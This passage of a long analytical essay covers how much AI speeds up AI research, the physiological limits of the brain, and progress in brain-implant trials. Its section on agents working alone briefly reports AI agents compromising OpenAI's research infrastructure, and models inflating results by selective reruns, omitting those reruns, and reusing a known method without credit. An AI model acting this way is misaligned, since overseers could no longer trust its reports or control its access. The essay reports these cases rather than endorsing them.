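OpenAI uses a narrower measure, the share of researchers' tasks that its AI agents complete. In November 2026, it reported that in October agents working without any help had completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

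In its September report, OpenAI describes using an AI classifier to estimate from each session's record how long the task would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Agents needed more help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

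Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, which would raise the success rate, or assign harder ones as they come to trust the agents, which would lower it. So the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful at OpenAI, but it doesn't mean agents could do 46% of all the research there.

Usage grew even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report, at list prices. In August, agents already worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had many more chips. Agents spent much of their effort on writing code and monitoring runs, and very little on high-level planning.

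OpenAI's figures also include a pause, which Forethought left out of its model. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for release stopped for two weeks. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. Limits on one model may therefore slow research as a whole much less than they slow work on that model.

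### Agents working alone

The results look very different when an agent has to do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, credits for experiments and full web access, but it could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

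The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers took, but tested them on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and treated the failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent.

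The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. Those reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the humans later found, but the agents usually just added a caveat and continued in the same direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept both limits but think the papers were bad enough that the verdict still holds. Their test covers a week of the agent working alone, so it doesn't measure how much the agent would have helped if one of the researchers had checked on it each morning.

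*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that used a numerical score instead of human graders. Agents had to invent a way to improve a model after its main training. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

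Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's share was 2%, according to the full report (Owen 2026).

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. The records of their reasoning show that they recognised this effect. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. Such behaviour also creates work for a research group, because somebody has to check everything the agent reports.

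Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty went beyond having the idea.

The test covers only one invention, which was successful. Most human attempts at new training methods also fail, so 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. But the weakness remained in November, when Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

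### How both sets of results can be right

Part of the gap comes from testing different models. METR's figures include the effect of internal models stronger than the public ones, while Kirgis and colleagues used a model that is now several releases old. But the main reason for the gap is that speeding up a research group is a different task from replacing its judgment.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, with 80 spent on writing code and on running and checking experiments, and 20 on choosing what to try and deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second alone, the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster than before. The general formula is

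speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI helps with and s is how much faster that share becomes. An agent that tried the same project alone might fail every time, because it is bad at the other 20 hours. OpenAI would see agents finishing many tasks, METR would see faster progress, and the graders would still reject the paper.

Even if AI cut the 80 hours to zero, the other 20 would remain, so the researcher can never go more than five times faster. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress takes at least a roughly sixfold labour speed-up, even before counting the ideas already used up. If AI really has doubled progress at Anthropic, the work it doesn't help with was at most about a sixth of the total.

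That may be too small a share for judgment, but AI can also reduce the need for it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more of them. A group that can test ten ideas quickly has less need to pick the right one in advance. This works best when tests produce quick, clear results, which is also when agents do best on their own. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases of agents beating human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model.

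These studies are relevant to how much progress might speed up when a takeoff begins, but none of them measures a takeoff itself, which by definition begins only when AI no longer needs human judgment. Forethought estimated that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32 at that point, with a median of 8. If METR and Cotra are right, software at Anthropic is already improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it used to, which is above the bottom of that range even though people still choose the experiments.

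## Measurements of the brain: what stays slow in an augmented person

A person with a brain interface would still do part of their thinking with neurons, and better AI software doesn't make neurons faster. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the best-known comparison of neurons and computer hardware, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, whereas processors can exchange signals by light, at 300 million metres per second.

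Researchers have since measured signals inside living human brains, and most of them travel far more slowly than 120 metres per second.

### Signal speed and firing rates

The measurements come from people with severe epilepsy. Before operating, doctors place electrodes in or on the brain to find where the seizures start. They can then send a short pulse of current through one pair of electrodes and time the response at the others. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 74 patients. Signals on long connections travelled at about 3 to 6 metres per second in adults, roughly twice as fast as in children, and the adult response typically peaked 20 to 30 milliseconds after the pulse.

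That delay includes the time the receiving neurons take to respond. *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays* (Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues, 2022) separated this response time from travel time by fitting a model of both to recordings from 780 patients. In patients over 15, a signal took a median of 10.2 milliseconds to get from one region of the cortex to another, at a median speed of 3.9 metres per second. *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 patients and found a few very fast connections among many slow ones. Epilepsy may have affected some of these results, though van Blooijs and colleagues saw no consistent difference in the areas where seizures began.

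A treatment that made nerve fibres faster would be limited by space. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* explains that in fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. A fibre twice as wide has four times the cross-section, so doubling the speed of all the brain's long-distance fibres this way would take about four times the space.

Firing rates are low as well. A spike lasts about 2 milliseconds, and some neurons can fire 500 or more times a second, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), but most fire far less often. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* gives typical averages of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second for neurons in the living human cortex. Limited energy is part of the reason, and Marblestone and colleagues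 cite an estimate that the primate cortex can sustain only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

Comparing spikes with clock cycles somewhat understates what a neuron does, because a neuron combines signals from many other neurons before it fires, while a transistor only switches on or off. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that one neural operation is equivalent to a thousand transistor operations. At that ratio, a 2-gigahertz chip would still be 20,000 times as fast as a neuron firing 100 times a second.

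Slow signals limit how many steps the brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Newer measurements give a similar limit. A signal that takes 10 milliseconds to travel between regions can make the trip 100 times in a second, or 40 times if each trip takes 25 milliseconds, including the response. A chip completes two billion cycles in a second.

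### Volume, energy and heat

The human brain has about 80 billion neurons in 1,200 cubic centimetres and runs on about 15 watts. This is very efficient, since a single AI chip in a data centre can draw 700 watts or more. But a company that needs more computing can add chips, buildings and power lines, while an adult's brain has no room to grow inside the skull.

A larger skull would help less than one might expect, because signals would have further to travel. Bostrom calculates how big a system could be if any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. With nerve signals travelling at 120 metres per second, it could occupy 0.11 cubic metres, about 90 times the volume of a human brain. Under the same time limit, an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. At the measured median nerve speed of 3.9 metres per second, a biological system could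 be only about 2 centimetres across, so the human brain is already too big to meet the limit.

Any extra computing therefore has to go into an implant or outside the head, and heat limits what an implant can do. Aubry, Attali and colleagues (2025) summarise the international standard for implants in *ITRUSST consensus on biophysical safety for transcranial ultrasound stimulation*. In general, the implant's outer surface must stay within 2°C of the normal body temperature of 37°C, or the maker must keep the heat dose to the tissue below a set level, which for the brain is equivalent to two minutes at 43°C.

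Engineers convert these temperatures into limits on an implant's power. *BrainDistill* (2026) puts the limit at 15 to 40 milliwatts for a rise of 2°C. For a stricter limit of 1°C, *NeuroGator* gives 7.7 milliwatts, while *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives about 70 for the whole implant and 10 for its wireless link. The figures probably differ because heat from a larger implant spreads over more tissue. Even 70 milliwatts is a ten-thousandth of what a 700-watt AI chip uses, so a powerful AI could not run inside the head on hardware like today's. Columbia University's *Building Smarter Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a study that found a large gap between existing implants and the big, AI-equipped devices that developers hope to build.

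If the AI runs outside the head, the implant has to send it data. A device with 10,000 recording channels would need to transmit about 500 million bits per second, and one with a million channels would need to transmit more than 10 billion. Transmitting 10 billion bits per second on 10 milliwatts uses one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, per bit.

Recording the whole brain would take far more power. Marblestone and colleagues assume a minimum of one bit per neuron per millisecond, or 80 trillion bits per second for a human brain. Sending those bits at one picojoule each would take 80 watts, over five times what the brain itself uses. They think compression might reduce the data 10- to 100-fold, but even a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.8 watts, which is 80 times the link's power budget.

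These limits are less permanent than the speed of nerve fibres. Tissue can tolerate only so much heat from an implant, but engineers can keep reducing the energy used per bit, and AI could help them. Marblestone and colleagues also suggest that infrared light or ultrasound could carry more data than radio. And a useful implant may need to record only a small fraction of the brain's neurons.

### Ten bits per second

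A faster link helps only if the person has more to send. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second.

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely possibilities conveys

information = log₂ N

bits. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister explained to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this amounts to choosing among roughly 1,000 possible strings of letters every second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they make no difference to the text.

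The typist's fingers may be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, before making any moves.

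They collected figures for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking (average of 17 languages) | 39 |

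The figure of about 10 bits per second is a rough average across tasks, some of which run at three to five times that rate. Estimates also depend on the method. Speech has a rate of 39 bits per second in the table, but only 13 if each character counts as one bit, as in the typing example. All these rates are tiny beside the 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit. According to Zheng and Meister, a single neuron in the cortex can carry about as much information as the behaviour of the whole person.

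Musk also gives 10 bits per second as the speed of typing, but he attributes the limit to the fingers. Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in thought itself. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about the same speed, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

Critics have questioned what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious control that keeps people standing and walking, though he called the argument "airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the answer, calculates that it takes 465 bits per second just to describe a person's posture:

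14 joint groups × log₂(10 positions) × 10 times a second ≈ 465

This calculation treats each joint's position as unrelated to the positions of the other joints and to its own position a tenth of a second earlier. A walking body is much more predictable than that. The nervous system does handle more than 10 bits per second, but most of the extra goes to things like balance, which a person has no reason to send to an AI.

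A more serious objection is that nearly all the data come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that there may be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that such experiments can't detect. The cube and card results make such a stream less likely, since those tasks involve little movement, but they measure memorising, not thinking in general.

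Even so, Jiang expects the benefits of a faster interface to level off. An implant with more electrodes might pick up a word that someone is considering, reading silently or trying not to say. The person still needs attention to recognise the word and choose to send it before it counts as their message. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly told Scientific American that neural engineering may never overcome the speed limit on conscious thought.

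Getting new abilities into the brain could be slow too. Jiang gives the example of copying one pianist's brain activity into another person. That activity developed through years of practice with the first pianist's body, but it would have to match the second person's hands, muscles and sense of touch. An implant might make practice more efficient, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain, which would matter more to an augmented scientist.

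A person who took in 10 bits per second by ordinary means for 100 years, without sleeping, would collect less than 4 gigabytes. AI systems can share that much by copying a file.

### A fast machine attached to a slow brain

The formula for speeding up only part of a research project, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a merged human. Let b be the share of a task that must pass through the brain at its old speed, and let s be how many times faster the rest becomes. Then

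speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

Suppose a task takes 100 hours and 10 of them need the brain. A machine that is 1,000 times faster cuts the other 90 hours to about five minutes. The task still takes just over 10 hours, so it is done only about 9.9 times faster.

| Share of the task that needs the brain | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if the machine is a million times faster |
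|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column shows what happens when the machine becomes another thousand times faster. An AI working alone gets the full thousandfold gain. A merged human whose brain does 10% of the work gets about 1% faster, and one whose brain does 1% gets about 10% faster. So the benefit of better AI to a merged human soon runs out.

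At that point, more can be gained by speeding up the human part. If five of the brain's ten hours go on typing and reading, an interface that removed this delay would make the whole task nearly 20 times faster than it was originally, instead of 9.9 times. This is probably the best argument for a high-speed interface. But the gain can happen only once, because the remaining five hours are thinking. If Zheng and Meister are right, slow typing accounts for much less than half of the original ten hours.

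Amdahl's law assumes that the machine sits idle while the person thinks, but the machine could work on another task. If the person is already busy all the time, this raises the speed-up only from 9.9 to 10, because someone who must spend 10 hours on each task can't finish more than 10 tasks in 100 hours. Adding people would get more tasks done at once, but it wouldn't speed up a project in which each decision depends on the result of the one before.

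### Parallel neurons and hardware outside the skull

A system with slow parts can still be intelligent. Until recently, people were better than computers at most intellectual work despite having components millions of times slower, because billions of neurons work at the same time. Jiang points out that brain volume increased several thousandfold over the evolution of mammals, while the timing of brain rhythms hardly changed. Bostrom observes that fairly minor differences in brain size and wiring separate humans from other apes. An implant that improved the brain's wiring might therefore make someone much more intelligent without speeding up their neurons.

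But conscious thought doesn't seem to use this parallel processing. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could weigh them all at once would have a great advantage. People who try to do two tasks together have to delay one of them. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why humans can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

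The weakest point in the physiological case against merging is that nobody knows what makes the brain handle thoughts one at a time. If a small group of circuits is responsible, an implant might bypass it. Someone with a thousand parallel trains of thought, each running at 10 bits per second, would be a very different kind of person. If the whole cortex works this way, engineers would have to rebuild most of the brain. Advanced AI might discover which is true, but nobody can yet estimate when or how likely that is.

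Hardware outside the skull avoids the limits on volume and energy, and only the implant's own electronics heat the brain. Distance adds little delay, since light in a glass fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, half the median time a signal takes between two regions of the same brain. A person could, in principle, use a distant data centre as extra brain tissue.

The extra tissue would run at the pace of biological neurons if it needed input from them at every step. If it did most of its thinking without them, it would be fast, but the brain would contribute very little.

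### When a hybrid becomes an AI

As the brain's share of the work approaches zero, the hybrid's speed and the way it works approach those of an AI alone. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in *Superintelligence*, arguing that sending more data into a brain would not help people think faster unless the neural machinery that makes sense of the data were upgraded too. That machinery is nearly the whole brain, and its replacement would be a general AI, which could run just as well on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

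The change could happen gradually, for convenience. Jiang notes that a decoder can already reduce the number of selections a user makes by predicting what they want to say. A merged human could also let the AI act on its predictions without asking for confirmation. Each confirmation they gave up would leave one more decision to the software but make the pair faster, and a competitor who had given up more would be faster still.

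A hybrid could be slower than an AI and still do better work if the brain contributed something the AI lacked. By the end of a takeoff, there would be little intellectual work of that kind left, but the person might still decide what the AI should aim for or refuse a plan. Someone who made only those judgments could have a large influence while doing a tiny share of the work, and 10 bits per second is plenty for choosing between plans.

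The faster the AI, the larger the share of the total time such judgments take. Suppose an AI spends a week preparing a plan and a person takes an hour to judge it. The hour adds 0.6% to the total. If a later AI can prepare the same plan in 10 minutes, the hour becomes 86% of the total, and a rival who leaves out the human finishes in a seventh of the time. To limit the delay, people would have to make fewer judgments per plan as AI got faster, with each judgment covering more of what the AI does.

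They could also make those judgments without an implant, since they can approve or reject a plan by typing a few words. A fast connection to the brain therefore helps very little here. An implant would have to improve the judgment itself, by helping the person understand a plan they otherwise couldn't follow, and measurements of signal speed and bandwidth can't show whether that is possible.

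## Clinical trials: how fast brain interfaces have improved

Nearly every human trial of a brain interface has tested how well a paralysed person can send commands or words from their brain. A few small experiments have tested whether stimulating the brain improves memory, which is closer to what an augmented scientist would need. The trials with paralysed people go back further and have numerical results, so they are the best record of how fast human engineers have improved these devices.

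### Cursor control

The BrainGate trials, which several American universities and hospitals now run together, began in 2004. The first participant, a man with paralysed arms and legs, had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. Hochberg and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that he could move a cursor well enough to open simulated emails and work a television. They didn't report his speed in bits per second, so any numerical comparison of speeds has to start with later results.

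Later trials use a grid of squares. One square lights up, the user selects it, and another lights up. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, calculate the information rate as

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, as if the user had to press backspace. Their grid had 36 squares, which makes a correct selection worth about 5.1 bits. The fastest of their three participants reached 3.7 bits per second, or one correct selection every 1.4 seconds.

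| Date | Bits per second | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.93 | BrainGate's T6, a woman with the paralysing disease ALS |
| February 2017 | 2.2 | T6 again |
| February 2017 | 3.7 | BrainGate's T5, a man with a spinal cord injury |
| March 2024 | 4.61 | Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient |
| Later in 2024 | about 8, then 9.51 | Arbaugh again |
| Before October 2026 | 10.39 | Neuralink's previous record |
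| October 2026 | 11.32 | Neuralink's P15 |

The figures for Arbaugh come from ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026 another participant had passed 10 bits per second within a week of starting. The latest record was set in tests that Neuralink described in October. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that six participants beat their own best scores and three beat 10.39 bits per second.

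The rows don't all measure the same thing. T6's score in 2015 came from typing whatever she wanted to say, which takes more thought than hitting a lit square. But Pandarinath and colleagues found that the extra thought changed performance by only about 30%, far too little to explain the two- to fourfold gap between the studies. Antipov (2026) warns in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that laboratories also use different tasks and ways of counting. The number of squares alone can matter a lot. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct selection would be worth 9.8 bits instead of 5.1, so a user who kept up the same pace would nearly double their score. Smaller squares are harder to hit, but a device with precise control scores higher on a finer grid.

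Grid scores also overstate how much a person can communicate. T5 typed 39 correct characters a minute with the same implant that gave him 3.7 bits per second on the grid. His typing conveyed only 0.65 bits per second, assuming one bit per character of English, the figure Zheng and Meister used for typists.

### Speech

A speech implant records from the parts of the cortex that control the lips, tongue and throat while a person tries to talk. Every 80 milliseconds, the system at the University of California, Davis, estimates which basic sound of English the person is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words, so some of the information in the finished sentence comes from the model's training on English and not from the person's brain.

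The first such decoder for someone who had lost their speech appeared in 2021 and had a 50-word vocabulary, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. Two years later, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), decoded speech several times faster than anyone had managed with a cursor or imagined handwriting.

| Date | Method | Words per minute | Wrong words |
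|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cursor on a screen keyboard (BrainGate) | about 8 | not comparable |
| 2021 | Imagined handwriting (BrainGate) | about 18 | not comparable |
| August 2023 | Attempted speech (Stanford) | 62 | 23.8% |
| August 2023 | Attempted speech (UCSF) | 78 | about 28% in a simulation with 39,000 words |
| June 2026 | Attempted speech (UC Davis), daily use | 56 | 3.5% in tests at about 50 words per minute |
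| October 2026 | Attempted speech (Neuralink) | 75 | 5.8% |

The handwriting speed comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The article also describes a newer BrainGate system that decodes attempted finger movements into text at 22 words per minute. UCSF's *Brain Implants That Help Paralyzed People Speak Just Broke New Records* reports that the participant who reached 78 words per minute had lost her speech to a stroke and had previously managed 14 words per minute on her usual device.

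Speed has not improved since then, but accuracy has. This mattered more to patients than extra speed would have, because at a 24% error rate a listener loses about one word in four. Neuralink's decoder gets about one word in 17 wrong from a vocabulary of 125,000. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the figures come from one participant with ALS in the first week of use, and that the trial will enrol about six people. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words per minute is an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute.

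The UC Davis implant has much more evidence behind it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a 45-year-old man with ALS for nearly two years after his operation. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, communicated 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. Carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, after which he could use it for up to 19 hours without more help.

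By his own strict ratings, the decoder got 53% of his sentences exactly right. He rated another 26% as mostly correct and corrected 13% himself. He could also move a cursor at 2.9 bits per second, although his electrodes were in the speech area. That is a quarter of Neuralink's record, but he arguably benefited more from his implant than anyone has from a faster cursor, so bits per second are a poor guide to an implant's usefulness.

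### Calculating a doubling time

To get a doubling time, divide the length of a period by the number of doublings in it:

doubling time = years / log₂(final rate / starting rate)

Between 2015 and October 2026, the record for controlling a cursor with a brain interface rose from 0.93 to 11.32 bits per second, a factor of 12.2. That is 3.6 doublings in about 11 years, or one every three years. The doubling time would be very different if measured from another starting point.

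| Period | Rise in bits per second | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to October 2026 | 0.93 to 11.32 | 3.6 | about 3 years |
| February 2017 to October 2026 | 3.7 to 11.32 | 1.6 | about 6 years |
| March 2024 to October 2026 | 4.61 to 11.32 | 1.3 | about 2 years |
| End of 2024 to October 2026 | 9.51 to 11.32 | 0.25 | about 7 years |

Progress came in bursts. Scores rose quickly until 2017, rose only 25% over the next seven years, doubled in 2024 and then slowed again. Words per minute also rose unevenly. They increased from 8 to 75 in under ten years, which is also a doubling about every three years, but all of that growth had happened by August 2023.

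Three years is the fairest single figure for the whole period. That is six times Forethought's figure of six months for AI software, though the two measure different kinds of progress.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* from 2024, Musk expected Neuralink to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Two years later, the record was 11.32 bits per second. If the record doubles every three years, it will reach 100 bits per second around 2036 and a million in the 2070s. To reach a million by mid-2029, it would have to double about every two months from now on.

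### When the user is the limit

In a cursor task, a person must notice the target, decide to move and carry out the movement, so the person's abilities limit the score even with a perfect decoder. According to Tesla North, able-bodied people usually reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Neuralink's best users already exceed that, and are close to the roughly 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister found across many human activities.

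This makes the doubling time misleading in both directions. Devices were catching up with the speed of the hand as they went from 0.93 to about 9 bits per second, and there is no reason to expect the same pace beyond that speed. But the slowdown since 2024 doesn't prove that the devices stopped improving, because the implant may now pick up more than the user can express by choosing squares.

Neuralink is trying to get around part of this limit with a cursor that jumps straight to the object the decoder predicts the user wants. This could save the time spent steering the cursor across the screen, but the user still has to choose the target. Łysoń sees the jumping cursor as a move away from copying the hand and mouse and towards controls designed for the brain.

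Paradromics tests its implant without a human user. It plays known sounds to a sheep and measures how well a computer can identify them from signals in the animal's auditory cortex. In *Think Fast*, the company reports a rate above 200 bits per second, which it says is over 20 times faster than Neuralink's first results. A Paradromics poster (2026) reports a delay of 56 milliseconds.

The claim of "20 times faster" compares the data rate from a sheep listening with the rate from a man making choices. The sheep result is good evidence that hardware can carry more than 200 bits per second out of a brain. It doesn't show whether a person has that much information to send, and Paradromics itself estimates that transcribed speech carries only about 40 bits per second.

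### Better decoders and better implants

Decoders can be replaced without surgery, unlike electrodes, so knowing how much past progress came from each helps estimate how quickly AI could improve brain interfaces. The clearest evidence comes from people whose scores rose while they kept the same implant.

T6 and another participant, T7, both more than doubled their scores between the two BrainGate studies, T6 from 0.93 to 2.2 bits per second and T7 from 0.64 to 1.4. The second study used newer decoding methods, which Pandarinath and colleagues took from earlier work in animals and people. Arbaugh's score also doubled in 2024, from 4.61 to 9.51, even though most of his electrodes had stopped working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes still worked. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, so Arbaugh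 was setting records with roughly 100 to 150, not many more than the first BrainGate participant had 20 years earlier.

Together, the gains by T6 and Arbaugh make up about 2.3 of the 3.6 doublings since 2015. Those gains reflect the users' own practice as well as better software, and nobody has separated the two effects. The other 1.3 doublings are differences between participants, whose implants and software also differed. Even if hardware accounted for all of that difference, it would have doubled performance only once in about eight years.

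The UC Davis implant improved in the same way, using its original 256 electrodes throughout. A 2024 paper on the same man, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reports 90.2% accuracy with the full vocabulary on the second day of use and 97.5% after training on more data. Card and colleagues later replaced the decoder's neural network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reached 99.2% in their best test.

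Two of the biggest improvements for that man did not come from the decoder or the electrodes. His speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and only moved his face as if speaking, which he found less tiring. This reduced accuracy somewhat. His average use rose from 3.7 hours a day to 9.5 after day 281, when a change in the terms of the trial let his carers connect the system without a researcher in the house.

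Neuralink's decoder work in October 2026 is the field's closest parallel to how AI companies make progress. The company had spent more than two years collecting over 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its trial participants, most without notes on what the person was trying to do. It trained a model to find recurring patterns in them. The model turns noisy signals, which drift from day to day, into a steadier form that an ordinary decoder can use.

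The main benefit was less calibration. Participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on it, and Łysoń reports that some now need only about 10. The advance is that each calibration lasts longer. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder last calibrated about 20 months earlier. Calibration could already be quick, since BrainGate's *publications timeline* lists a 2018 paper in which people gained control of a cursor in under four minutes.

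Neuralink also wants a single model that is trained on everyone's recordings and works for a new patient immediately. So far, combining participants' data has not improved live control. By contrast, every copy of an AI model has everything gained in training. If pooling did work, each new patient's recordings would improve the device for all the others, but the data would still grow only as fast as people could record it. Thirty people recording for ten hours a day would add about 110,000 hours a year, however many chips Neuralink had for training.

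Hardware has changed more slowly. BrainGate's first participant had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Arbaugh had 1,024 in 2024, which is one doubling every six years. The number of working electrodes barely grew between the two, though a larger share, 39%, still worked in the participant after Arbaugh. Durability takes years to test. Paradromics has four years of reliable recordings from sheep, and software could not have produced them sooner.

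Trials so far suggest that AI could help most with the part of the device that has improved fastest. That part is also closest to its performance limit, at least for cursor control.

### Has any implant made people think better?

Speech and cursor implants aren't designed to raise intelligence. The closest thing to a trial of cognitive enhancement is a set of memory experiments, nearly all in people with severe epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures.

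The best-known study of a memory prosthesis is *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018). The hippocampus is a part of the brain that helps form new memories. Signals pass from one region of it, CA3, to another, CA1, as a person takes in something to remember. The researchers recorded both regions while patients looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out. They used the successful attempts to build a model that predicts CA1 activity from CA3 activity. They then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at a new picture.

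Across eight patients, short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37% and memory after a longer delay by 35%. These are relative gains, so someone who would have recognised 50 pictures out of 100 would recognise about 68.

In a less encouraging follow-up from the same research programme, Roeder and colleagues (2024) tested 14 patients with fixed stimulation patterns meant to help them remember particular kinds of picture, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in only 22% of the combinations of patient and picture type, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. Results were best in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Their performance changed in 38% of combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline.

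Other experiments have had mixed results too. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the side of the temporal lobe in 25 patients, but only when a computer predicted from their brain activity that they were about to forget a word. Recall improved by about 15%. But when Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients, without adjusting the stimulation to brain activity, memory got worse.

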